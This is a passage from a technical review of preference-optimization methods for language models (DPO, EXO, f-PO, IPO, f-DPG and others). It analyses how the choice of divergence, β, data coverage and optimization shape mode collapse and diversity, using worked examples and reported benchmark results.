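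| Fitting divergence | People prefer 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 (forward KL, DPO) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| α = 0.5 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 26 |
| α = 0.1 | 9.2 | 29 | 126 |
| α = 0 (reverse KL, EXO) | 10 | 32 | 139 |

These figures assume that the policy learns overall preference rates and doesn't memorize individual verdicts. The figures are also inconsistent with one another. EXO's odds of 10 to 1 for A over B and 32 to 1 for B over C would imply 316 to 1 for A over C, not 139 to 1, so no policy can match all three.

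The effect is much like lowering β. With a uniform reference, EXO at β = 0.5 turns a 2-to-1 preference into a policy that makes the preferred response 100 times as probable as the other, which DPO would do at β = 0.15. An experiment that trains both methods on human verdicts at the same β therefore changes the target distribution as well as the divergence used to fit it.

### Ratio matching and calibration

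Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, noticed that f-PO's pairwise loss can move the optimum away from q = p, where p is the true preference probability and q is the model's. Their example is the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the two KLs, without smoothing. They are right that the optimum moves, but their formula for it, p = q^(1−q), can't be correct because the probabilities it gives the two possible outcomes of a comparison don't sum to 1. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives q ≈ 0.60 when p is 2/3.

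Their alternative keeps DPO's target. Let R be the model's odds against the annotator's choice, so that R = exp(−(r_w − r_l)) for implicit rewards r_w and r_l. The corresponding human odds are R_data. A *Bregman divergence* measures the gap between them using a strictly convex function h:

h(R_data) − h(R) − h′(R)(R_data − R).

This is how far h lies above its own tangent line, and it is zero only when the two odds are equal. R_data is unknown, but multiplying it by the probability of the observed verdict gives the probability of the opposite verdict. Kim and colleagues can therefore replace the term that contains it with an average over real comparisons in which the two responses have swapped places and R has become 1/R. The loss for one comparison is then

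R h′(R) − h(R) − h′(1/R).

One choice of h recovers DPO. Every other valid h changes only the weight on each comparison and has the same optimum if the policy is flexible enough. Kim and colleagues favor a version called scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), which has an adjustable exponent λ. Suppose the model gives one response 10 to 1 odds of being preferred over another. Each time people choose that response, the reward gap is pushed up by 0.09 under DPO and by 2.5 under SBA with λ = 1. Each time they choose the other, the gap is pushed down by 0.91 under DPO and by 25 under SBA. The downward push is ten times as strong under both objectives, so the pushes cancel when people also prefer the first response at 10 to 1.

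For positive λ, the loss falls without limit as R approaches zero. Kim and colleagues therefore keep R at or above 0.01 in their main experiments, which leaves the optimum unchanged for preferences weaker than 100 to 1.

*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is meant to prevent likelihood displacement. It adds two squared penalties to the DPO loss to pull log(π/π_ref) toward 1/(2β) for the preferred response and −1/(2β) for the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues call the method mode-seeking because its loss is an upper bound on the penalized reward objective, and hence on a reverse KL to the target.

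Lowering a bound doesn't guarantee the same optimum, however, and Cal-DPO's target differs from DPO's when verdicts conflict. The squared penalties alone are smallest when the two log-ratios differ by (2p − 1)/β, while DPO's target has a difference of log(p/(1 − p))/β. With β = 0.1 and a 2-to-1 preference, the full Cal-DPO loss is minimized at odds of about 21 to 1 relative to the reference, compared with 1,024 to 1 for DPO.

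### The reported gains

Ji and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to hold helpful conversations (part of Anthropic's HH dataset). Han and colleagues repeated the set-up with f-PO and took the DPO and EXO results from the earlier paper. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one the dataset's annotators had chosen.

| Task and source of labels | DPO (%) | EXO (%) | f-PO (%) |
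|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, human verdicts | 30.5 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| TL;DR, reward model | 41.0 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| HH, human verdicts | 37.0 | 51.0 | 56.0 |
| HH, reward model | 49.0 | 60.0 | 63.5 |

The reward-model rows for DPO and EXO are the best test of the fitting divergence. Both methods used four responses per prompt, the same weights from the same reward model and the same values of β_r and β_π, so only the direction of the KL differed. EXO's 23-point lead on summaries is too large to be chance. Its 11-point lead on dialogue is less certain, because Ji and colleagues used 100 prompts and the difference has a standard error of up to seven points. They also chose β_r and β_π by tuning EXO. The comparison suggests that the direction of the KL can matter a great deal, at least at those settings.

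In the rows for human verdicts, hard labels make EXO's optimum sharper than DPO's, so the gains there can't be credited to the fitting divergence alone. Han and colleagues also chose f-PO's α by comparing results, and 0.1 did best. In the TL;DR reward-model setting, they list EXO's win rate against the starting model as 84.5 percent, below f-PO's 87.5 percent, but Ji and colleagues' own table gives EXO 88.5 percent.

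Ji and colleagues also compared EXO with DPO on the film-review task that Rafailov and colleagues had used for DPO. EXO achieved higher reward than DPO at every level of KL from the reference. By the identity for the penalized objective, EXO's policies were therefore closer to the target in reverse KL, which EXO minimizes. The two methods would have tied if both had reached the target. The extended DPO loss did worse with eight responses per prompt than with four, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the loss being closer to a true forward KL.

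Kim and colleagues later compared many of these losses on single-turn HH dialogue, again with Pythia 2.8B but β = 0.1 instead of 0.5. The second column below gives each loss's fitted odds for a 2-to-1 human preference, calculated as in the previous table.

| Loss | Fitted odds | Win rate (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.0 | 48.5 | 2.80 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 3.3 | 54.5 | 2.53 |
| f-PO, Jeffreys | 4.1 | 51.5 | 2.44 |
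| f-PO, α = 0.1 | 9.2 | 52.0 | 2.30 |
| f-PO, reverse KL (EXO) | 10 | 49.5 | 2.32 |
| Ratio matching, LSIF | 2.0 | 50.5 | 2.91 |
| Ratio matching, SBA | 2.0 | 57.0 | 3.01 |

EXO's lead over DPO on HH shrank from 14 points to one. If much of the original lead came from sharper fitted odds, I would expect a lower β to reduce it, since a lower β already makes DPO's target sharp. This is only one possible explanation, because the two HH experiments also differed in other ways.

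The entropy column supports it, though. Entropy falls almost steadily as the fitted odds rise, and the ratio-matching losses, which keep DPO's optimum, have slightly more entropy than DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower diversity to f-PO's divergences covering the target less well than the forward KL does, but the sharper optimum could explain it without any difference in coverage. Training DPO at several values of β would help separate the two explanations.

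SBA's lead of 8.5 points is also hard to attribute to the choice of divergence. LSIF (least-squares importance fitting) is the SBA loss with λ = 1, multiplied by eight. Multiplying by eight does not change the optimum or the relative weight of any comparison, yet SBA with λ = 1 won 56.5 percent and LSIF won 50.5 percent. Step size or chance therefore explains most of the lead. The 57.0 percent in the table is also the best result from eight values of λ, which gave win rates from 46 to 57 percent on 100 test prompts.

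On AlpacaEval 2, Kim and colleagues raised Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate from 15.1 to 19.1 percent by replacing DPO's loss with SBA. This is better evidence for ratio matching, because the two losses have the same optimum and the benchmark has 805 prompts. Both teams also combined their losses with SimPO's reward. Han and colleagues gained between 0.6 and 2.2 points over SimPO on four models after tuning α, and Kim and colleagues gained 2.2 points on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral. With SimPO's margin, swapping two responses no longer turns R into 1/R, so ratio matching doesn't guarantee an unchanged optimum in these runs.

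### Quality and robustness as reasons for a reverse KL

The same question arises for diffusion models, which make images by removing noise over many steps. Computing the probability of a finished image is impractical, so Diffusion-DPO, the standard adaptation of DPO, uses the probability of the whole sequence of steps. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) extend Ji and colleagues' theorem to these sequences in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*. With many samples from the reference, Diffusion-DPO has the same gradient as a forward KL from the target to a flattened policy.

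They blame this forward KL for blurry or diluted images and replace it with a pairwise reverse KL that uses smoothed hard labels, as EXO does. To train on single steps, they need the loss to be convex in the reward gap. DPO's log loss is always convex, but the reverse KL loss is convex only over a limited range, so they assume that training stays within it. They report the best PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference for images, with every base model and test set they tried. They also report more diverse images, which would be surprising if the reverse KL worked by concentrating on a few modes.

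Ji and colleagues and the diffusion paper both aim for mode-seeking behavior to improve quality, while Li and colleagues, in their work on α-DPO, aim for it to improve robustness. They argue that DPO is sensitive to mislabeled pairs because the forward KL is mass-covering. To limit the influence of outliers, they use an α-divergence and adjust α during training according to the observed preferences.

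The gradients of the pairwise losses for language models show how this could work. Suppose the model gives odds of about 150 to 1 that an annotator chose the worse response. DPO's gradient moves the reward gap toward the annotator's choice with a strength of 0.99, twice its strength on a pair that the model rates as even. EXO's gradient has a strength of 0.08, about a twentieth of its strength on an even pair. For any α below 1, f-PO's gradient also approaches zero as the model's disagreement with the label grows. The small gradient protects the model from isolated labeling errors once it has learned the general pattern, but it also makes the model slow to correct confident mistakes.

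Ji and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about errors, warning that an accurate reward model matters more for mode-seeking methods such as EXO and PPO. Both positions can be right if they concern different kinds of error. Scattered mislabels contradict most of the other data, so a loss that gives them less weight discards little useful information. But a reward model that consistently overrates one kind of answer creates a false peak in the target distribution, and a mode-seeking method may converge on it.

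The α-DPO paper also treats individual preferences as noise, along with labeling mistakes. That makes sense if the aim is to produce the image most people like best. But it makes it harder to reproduce the distribution of what people prefer, because the third of people who choose B over A in the running example are reporting their tastes correctly.

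## When mode-seeking or mass-covering behavior follows

Ji and colleagues chose reverse KL for EXO because they expected it to concentrate the policy on the best responses, while Wang and colleagues offered a forward KL penalty in f-DPO, which they expected to preserve variety. Both expectations come from the example of fitting a single Gaussian to a distribution with two peaks, which it can't match. A language model can also concentrate because its target distribution is already concentrated, or because training stalls before reaching a broader target.

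### Policies that can reach their target

A policy that can represent its target has the same optimum under forward and reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues write that the Gaussian intuition may fail for flexible distributions, including large language models.

The intuition is weaker still for the penalty toward the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues' proof that a forward KL penalty isn't a forward KL fit compares how the two objectives change as a response gains a little probability. The forward KL from a fixed target h falls at the rate h(y)/π(y). The penalized reward rises at the rate r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y). For the two gradients to agree, these rates must match up to a positive factor c and a constant k, which the sum-to-one constraint absorbs. This requires

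c h(y) = (r(y) + k) π(y) + β π_ref(y).

The policy appears on the right-hand side, so h would have to change during training, except in the trivial case where every response has the same reward.

In the running example, with a uniform reference and β = 1, the objective with a forward KL penalty has a target of 0.593 for A, 0.266 for B and 0.142 for C. Suppose again that B and C must have equal probability, so the policy cannot match this target. Minimizing the forward KL from the target gives A a probability of 0.593, minimizing the reverse KL gives it 0.605, and maximizing the penalized reward gives it 0.625. The objective with the supposedly mass-covering penalty therefore produces the most concentrated policy of the three.

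A true forward KL fit is supervised learning on responses drawn from the target. Sampling from the target is usually impractical, but some methods generate many responses, keep those with high rewards and train on them. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest viewing this filtering as an approximate forward KL fit.

GX-Chen and colleagues' simulation shows how strongly the rewards, the reference and β shape the target. The policy chooses among 100 tokens, and the reward has two peaks, with heights of 0.75 and 1. The reference makes the higher peak about a seventh as probable as the lower one. The odds formula predicts a tie at β ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation the lower peak was more probable at β = 0.15 and the higher one at β = 0.10. By the same formula, the peaks' probabilities are within a factor of two of each other only for β between about 0.10 and 0.21. At β = 0.01, the odds are 10 billion to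 1 in favor of the higher peak.

The type of penalty still affects the odds. In the earlier example of a 0.1 reward gap at β = 0.001, a reverse KL penalty gives odds of more than 10^43 to 1. With only two responses, a forward KL penalty gives odds of 200 to 1, so the policy is still far from diverse.

The target explains less in one of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to answer with a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, so the target keeps the reference's odds between the two at every β. Yet all but one of the ordinary runs, over a range of β values and random seeds, ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the reference favors, and the rest on 2. The target's odds are the same in every run, so they can't explain why different runs settled on different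 answers.

The objective does little to prevent this when β is small, as in the earlier example with five responses. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, changes the reward, and many runs that used it kept both answers.

### Pass/fail rewards and unreachable targets

Dymetman studies this kind of pass/fail reward and is more critical of the reverse KL. As β goes to zero, the exponential target approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference model restricted to correct answers. Among distributions that produce only correct answers, the filtered model has the smallest KL(policy‖reference).

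The target's closeness to the filtered model depends on the direction of the KL divergence. In the earlier example with five responses, the reference is correct half the time. At β = 0.1, the forward KL from the filtered model to the target is 0.00005. The reverse KL is infinite because the target gives incorrect answers a tiny probability and the filtered model gives them none. An ordinary language model also gives every response some probability, so its reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite however good it is. Training therefore can't use that quantity to compare policies and has to use the exponential target with β above zero.

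Choosing β is awkward because its effect depends on the reference. The target multiplies the reference's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). For the target to be correct 90 percent of the time, β must be 0.23 if the reference is correct 10 percent of the time, and 0.45 if it is correct half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the target's share of correct answers and calculating β from that.

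A small β is a problem when the policy can't reach the target. The reverse KL to the target has two terms, one for the policy's error rate and one for how the policy spreads probability within the correct responses and within the incorrect ones. Lowering β changes only the error-rate term, which, when β is small, grows by roughly 1/β per unit of probability on incorrect responses. At β = 0.01, each percentage point of errors adds about 1 to the KL.

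Dymetman illustrates this with four policies for the five-response example, in which the filtered model gives the three correct responses probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The "slightly leaky" policy keeps these proportions among correct responses but errs 7 percent of the time. The "concentrated" policy errs 2 percent of the time and gives the third response 88 percent of the time. The last policy always gives the first response, which is the least likely correct response under the reference.

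| Policy | Correct (%) | Reverse KL to target, β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | Forward KL from filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Slightly leaky | 93 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 6.75 | 0.07 |
| Concentrated | 98 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 2.53 | 0.91 |
| Always the first response | 100 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | infinite |

The filtered model is best in every column. But if the policy family doesn't contain it, lowering β reverses the order of the other three. The slightly leaky policy ranks below the concentrated one once β is below about 0.064, and below the policy with a single response once β is below about 0.038. The forward KL from the filtered model is much lower for the leaky policy than for the concentrated one, and it is infinite for the policy with a single response.

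Whether a language model faces such a choice depends on what it can represent. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some reference models and simple tests of correctness, no model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered model exactly. By comparison, a model can easily memorize a single correct answer. The proofs don't show how large the mismatch is for the models and tasks that developers use.

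Dymetman's demonstration uses three-token responses from a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2. A response is correct if its first and last tokens match, and the reference is correct about 35 percent of the time. The policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it can't match the first token directly. At β = 0.2, training put 97 percent of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the policy can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97 percent on 000 alone.

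The best forward KL fit within the same family stayed much closer to the filtered model, but it was correct only 39 percent of the time, barely more than the reference.

The demonstration also mixes two causes, limited capacity and optimization. Limited capacity explains why the policy drops six of the correct sequences and keeps only 000, 111 and 222. The further narrowing to 000 alone has to come from optimization. A policy that copies can write all three sequences in any proportions without an error, and among policies that make no errors, the penalized objective favors the one closest to the reference. A policy that keeps all three is closer to the reference than one that writes only 000.

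Dymetman's other results support this reading. When the policy could condition on both earlier tokens, and so could represent the filtered model, gradient ascent from the reference still collapsed at small β. Starting instead from the solution at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

The collapse doesn't require sampling noise. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response. The exact gradient of the average reward then raises a correct response's score in proportion to its current probability times the policy's error rate. In the five-response example, the first step raises the second response's score in proportion to 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11 and the first response's in proportion to 0.05, so the more probable response pulls ahead even though both are equally correct. The penalty for moving away from the reference opposes this in proportion to β, so at small β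 it acts too late or too weakly. In the experiment with 1 and 2, the same mechanism would amplify whichever answer happened to get ahead.

### Fitting one target with different divergences

Changing the fitting divergence while keeping the target fixed requires a method that works with any target. Go and colleagues developed one called f-DPG. It samples responses from the policy, gives each a *pseudo-reward* that depends on ρ, the ratio of the target's probability to the policy's, and applies an ordinary policy-gradient update. The table lists the pseudo-rewards, shifted so that they equal zero when ρ = 1. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target's and the policy's probabilities.

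| Fitting divergence | Pseudo-reward | ρ = 100 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ρ − 1 | 99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | log ρ | 4.61 | −4.61 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log((1 + ρ)/2) | 3.92 | −0.68 |
| Total variation | ½ or −½ | 0.50 | −0.50 |

A forward KL fit raises the probability of responses that the policy gives too rarely, while a reverse KL fit lowers the probability of responses that it gives too often. Suppose the target probabilities of responses A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy has collapsed to 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001. If each response has its own logit, the exact gradient pushes B's logit up with strength 0.30 under the forward KL and 0.006 under the reverse KL, so a reverse KL fit can recover from the collapse, but slowly.

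The forward KL's advantage is harder to exploit in practice. The policy samples B only once in 1,000 attempts, and that sample gets a pseudo-reward of about 300. Most batches contain no sample of B, and a batch with one produces a huge update.

Go and colleagues compared the four fits on 13 tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 small. One task used the exponential target for positive sentiment at β = 0.1, for which the reverse KL fit is ordinary penalized reinforcement learning. That fit reached by far the lowest reverse KL to the target and produced the most positive text, but it had low entropy and failed to reduce the other three divergences. The other fits reduced all four, and the Jensen–Shannon fit did best overall.

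Other tasks required a particular word to appear. The rarest, "Wikileaks", appears in about eight of every million texts from the original model. If the target is the filtered model and the policy still equals the original model, a text with this word gets a pseudo-reward of about 125,000 under the forward KL and 11 under the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Averaged over four such words, the forward KL fit did worse than the other usable fits on every divergence, including the forward KL itself.

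That result matters for the common claim about mass-covering. Across all tasks, forward KL fits had high diversity and weak alignment, while reverse KL fits had low diversity and strong alignment. But a fit that does worse than others on the divergence it minimizes is far from its optimum, so some of its diversity may be left over from the starting model. The f-DPO experiments raised the same doubt. Go and colleagues attribute the forward KL fit's lag to the variance of the pseudo-rewards, although the fit still lagged when they used larger batches to reduce that variance.

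No divergence was best on every task. Reverse KL gave the best results for balancing male and female pronouns in biographies. Total variation did poorly when the target was close to the starting model, because its pseudo-reward jumps between ½ and −½ even for tiny differences. Jensen–Shannon gave one of the best trade-offs between alignment and diversity in every experiment, which is consistent with its moderate pseudo-rewards in both directions. On the sentiment task, the four divergences ranked in roughly the same order as models grew to 1.5 billion parameters.

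In the experiment closest to GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, Go and colleagues used another pretrained model with the policy's architecture as the target, so the policy could match it exactly. The reverse KL fit lost a lot of entropy at first, then recovered it and eventually covered the rest of the target. The forward KL fit again lagged. A reverse KL fit can therefore look mode-seeking early in training even when its optimum isn't, and a developer who stopped then would keep the collapsed model.

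### Precision and coverage in theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues extended the comparison to a larger model and a reasoning task. They trained a prover with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and tested it on 200 more. They used the filtered model as the target and fitted the prover to it by minimizing an α-divergence, where, as before, α = 1 is the forward KL and α = 0 is the reverse KL.

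*Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *pass@256* is the chance that at least one of 256 attempts does. Pass@1 depends on precision, while pass@256 also depends on variety, because a hard theorem may have only an unusual proof. At α = 0.75, the model's pass@256 was among the best of all the methods, and its pass@1 was considerably better than the starting model's. At α of 0.005 or less, its pass@1 matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning, and its pass@256 was usually better.

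GRPO and the run with α = 0.001 gained precision and made many medium and hard problems easy, but they failed to solve some problems that the starting model could solve. The starting model overtook GRPO once each had 16 attempts per problem. On one problem, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. The run with α = 0.75 made fewer problems easy, but it failed on only three that the starting model could solve.

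The GRPO runs without a KL penalty are weak evidence against the reverse KL, because maximizing average reward alone doesn't require keeping more than one correct proof. The runs with different α are a better test because they have the same target distribution.

Even there, α changes more than the shape of the divergence. In the version Kruszewski and colleagues use, an incorrect proof gets a pseudo-reward of −1 and a correct one gets ρ^α − 1. If the policy gives a correct proof twice as often as the target does (ρ = 1/2), the pseudo-reward is −0.41 at α = 0.75, a substantial penalty for overuse, but only −0.0007 at α = 0.001. For small α, ρ^α − 1 is close to α log ρ, so the update is nearly the same as reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty of strength β = α. Moving α toward zero therefore resembles lowering β, which GX-Chen and colleagues and Dymetman both associate with collapse.

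GRPO with a stronger penalty (β = 0.1) improved fewer problems than plain GRPO but kept more of the hard ones solvable. The run with α = 0.75 still beat it on pass@k, so the penalty's strength may not fully explain the results. Sweeping β at comparable precision would be more informative than this single setting.

Runs with α of about 0.5 or more were unstable without a limit on the pseudo-rewards, which Kruszewski and colleagues capped at 10. At α = 0.75, the cap takes effect when the policy gives a correct proof less than about 1/24 of its target probability. Below that level, the pseudo-reward stops increasing as the proof's probability falls, so the successful method lacks the forward KL's most extreme corrections.

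Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the divergence rather than the target. They leave open whether the divergence has this effect because the policy has limited capacity or because of the course training takes. They propose testing this by starting near the forward KL and moving gradually toward the reverse KL. If the final model is more diverse than one trained near the reverse KL throughout, the course of training matters. If the two are equally diverse, the better explanation is the optimum available to a policy family of limited capacity.

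### Matching rewards within a group

Two other methods compare the policy with a target only on responses the policy has just sampled. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO) as an approximation to a forward KL fit. They argue that GRPO collapses because, without an entropy bonus, it minimizes the reverse KL to a distribution with all its probability on the highest-reward response. But with that target, a flexible policy would collapse under forward KL too.

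DMPO gives each response in the group a target share proportional to exp(r/T), where T is a temperature near 1. The policy's share for each response is proportional to the exponential of that response's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the mean squared difference between these shares to the GRPO loss.

When the policy gives a response far too little probability, squared error corrects it much more weakly than a forward KL does. Suppose a group has two responses with equal target shares, and the policy's shares are 0.999 and 0.001. The gradient on the second response's score has magnitude 0.5 under the forward KL, 0.007 under the reverse KL and 0.001 under squared error. Li and colleagues chose squared error because its gradient stays bounded, but this choice also removes the strong correction that makes a forward KL mass-covering.

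They also state that a perfect match makes the policy sample responses in proportion to exp(r/T). Averaging the log-probability over tokens changes this, as it did for SimPO. For two 400-token responses with rewards 0.1 apart and T = 1, a perfect match requires the total log-probabilities to differ by 40. The higher-reward response is then about 2 × 10^17 times as likely as the other, compared with 1.1 times under exp(r/T).

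DMPO improved results. On optimization problems such as finding short routes, Li and colleagues scored each valid solution relative to a standard solver's solution and gave invalid ones a score of zero.

| Benchmark | GRPO (%) | DMPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization problems, text | 40.1 | 43.9 |
| Optimization problems, images | 38.4 | 43.1 |
| Mathematics, average of six tests | 42.5 | 44.5 |

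These scores measure quality rather than variety, and DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's. Li and colleagues call this "structured diversity", but they also report that GRPO's answers shrank to fewer than 200 tokens while DMPO's stayed near 400, so longer reasoning could account for some of the gain. On the image problems, the matching term alone scored 38.5 percent, about the same as GRPO. FlowRL, an earlier method that fits a reward-weighted target with a reverse KL, scored 38.9 percent. The benefit seems to depend on combining the matching term with GRPO, and these figures are weak evidence that a forward KL fit explains it.

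*APO* (Wang, 2025) schedules α within one run, much as Kruszewski and colleagues propose. It starts at α = 0.9, near the forward KL, and moves toward 0.35 only when the policy is confident (low entropy over the sampled group) and improving (average reward above its recent level). If the policy is confident but no longer improving, α moves back toward the forward KL.

Five methods finished with similar rewards, between about 0.6 and 0.7, on mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B: the scheduled version, a fixed α of 0.6, another way of adapting α, and two rival methods. Wang concludes that the divergence had limited impact on this task. Values of α below about 0.3 caused entropy to collapse without a clear gain in reward.

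The method's design helps explain the similar rewards. APO measures the policy's shares relative to the policy that generated the group. In Wang's algorithm, these are the same policy when each update begins, so every response has an equal share and the policy is never far from the group's target. If half the responses are correct, the difference in push between a correct and an incorrect response is 1.54 at α = 0.9 and 1.75 at α = 0.35. Equal shares also mean maximum entropy, so the measured confidence is zero and the schedule would never leave α = 0.9. An implementation that updates the comparison policy less often would behave differently. Since Wang compares final rewards and not pass@k, the experiment can't answer the question Kruszewski and colleagues raise.

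### Telling the causes apart

At least for a reverse KL penalty, a developer can use the odds formula to check whether the target explains a policy's concentration. For two responses to the same prompt, the developer computes the log-odds under the reference, adds the reward gap divided by β, and compares the result with the log-odds under the trained policy. If the two values agree across many pairs, the policy has reached its target, and any concentration comes from the rewards, the reference and β.

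If the policy is more concentrated than the formula predicts, training may not have converged. Useful tests are Dymetman's change of starting point, longer training, and larger batches. If the policy recovers variety under these changes, the problem was optimization. Noise can also produce the opposite error, because a forward KL fit that has barely moved from a varied reference looks mass-covering.

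Limited capacity is the more likely cause when well-converged runs from different starting points agree with each other but not with the target, and when the remaining error depends on the fitting divergence. The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" then describe a real trade-off, as they do for the single Gaussian. So far, this has been clearly demonstrated only in small constructed families. Collapse also occurs without any limit on capacity, as with Go and colleagues' reachable target and Dymetman's unrestricted policy, so I would check optimization first in a language model whose target is still diverse.

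## What a finite set of comparisons leaves undetermined

A policy can also end up far from its target because the data don't fully specify the target. The derivations so far assumed that annotators compare every pair of responses many times. But a typical dataset has only two responses for each prompt and one judgment of which is better, and the loss doesn't directly constrain the probability of any other response.

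### Two compared responses and one unseen response

Suppose annotators compare A with B many times, prefer A two times out of three, and never see C. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of π(A) to π(B). The loss is lowest, at 0.637, whenever that ratio is 2.

| A | B | C | DPO loss | Reverse KL to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.637 | 0.20 |
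| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.637 | 0.46 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.637 | 0.94 |

The third policy almost always gives a response that nobody has judged, yet it has the same DPO loss as the first. DPO is practical because the normalizing constant Z cancels when the loss compares two responses, but Z was also the only term that involved the other responses. β determines the target ratio of A's probability to B's, but not their combined probability.

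In general, comparisons that link n responses to the same prompt fix n − 1 ratios between their probabilities but leave their total probability undetermined. If no comparison links one group of responses to another, the split of probability between the groups is also undetermined.

Reinforcement learning with a reward model doesn't have this gap. The reward model gives C some score, right or wrong, and the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy samples, including C. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need data covering every policy they might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the optimal one. Song and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that adds a KL penalty, measured on the policy's own samples, to the DPO loss.

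In the example, a very weak reverse KL penalty of this kind would select the policy 0.44, 0.22 and 0.35 from those with the lowest loss, and a weak forward KL penalty would select 0.44, 0.22 and 0.33. Both choices are sensible, but they use the reference to set C's share, and neither recovers the 0.10 that C would get if people had judged it.

### Unanimous preferences

If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap. DPO divides this gap by β, the strength of the KL penalty, to get the change in log-odds from the reference policy, so that change is infinite for any β. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO's optimum gives B zero probability, however large β is.

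Unanimity is common when only a few annotators judge each comparison. If 80 percent of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and with one annotator the result is always unanimous.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyze this problem together with that of unseen responses. They assume that each response appears in only one pair, with one verdict, and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and the preferred ones keep some probability, however small. If A was preferred to B and C was in no pair, probabilities of 0.01, 0 and 0.99 for A, B and C are as good as 1, 0 and 0. A larger β slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't change where training can end. Language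 models share parameters between responses, but Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumption is more realistic than it looks, because a model has billions of parameters and the data have only one or a few verdicts per pair.

Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from unanimity because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO skips the reward model and loses that protection. Their remedy, *identity preference optimization* (IPO), replaces the unbounded reward with a probability. Let P(y) be the chance that people prefer y to a response drawn from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. IPO's target is

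π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y)/β) / Z.

Since P lies between 0 and 1, the target can't shift the reference's log-odds by more than 1/β. Developers can train toward it without estimating P, by minimizing the average of

(log(u_w/u_l) − 1/(2β))²,

where u is again π/π_ref. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference, with everyone preferring the first, P is 3/4 and 1/4. IPO gives the first response a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, while DPO gives it 1 in both cases. In small simulations with three responses and one verdict on each pair, Azar and colleagues found that DPO always converged to a single response, while IPO with a strong penalty stayed near the reference.

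IPO doesn't determine the probability of unseen responses. Azar and colleagues prove that its optimum is unique if the comparisons cover the same responses as the reference, and they show that there are infinitely many optima if a third response is never compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism, that IPO keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities near the reference's ratio but not the probabilities themselves.

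*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) emphasizes that the IPO target also depends on which responses annotators see. In the running example with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, A is 4.3 times as likely as B if the comparisons draw on A, B and C equally. If 80 percent of the draws are C, which A and B both usually beat, the ratio falls to 3.3. DPO's target is the same in both cases.

A bounded shift can also leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. At β = 0.1, fitting a unanimous pair perfectly multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by e^5 ≈ 148. If the reference makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, it is still almost seven times as likely after the fit. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) counts this as a ranking failure, though it is also the intended effect of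 a penalty toward the reference.

### Likelihood displacement

So far, this shows only where training could end, and where it actually goes depends on how the model's parameters link different responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the preference loss decreases.

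A fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always a mistake. In the running example with β = 0.5, the target lowers B's probability from 0.33 to 0.20, so a dataset that contained only the comparison of B with C would show displacement even if the policy reached its target exactly. Whether displacement is harmful depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

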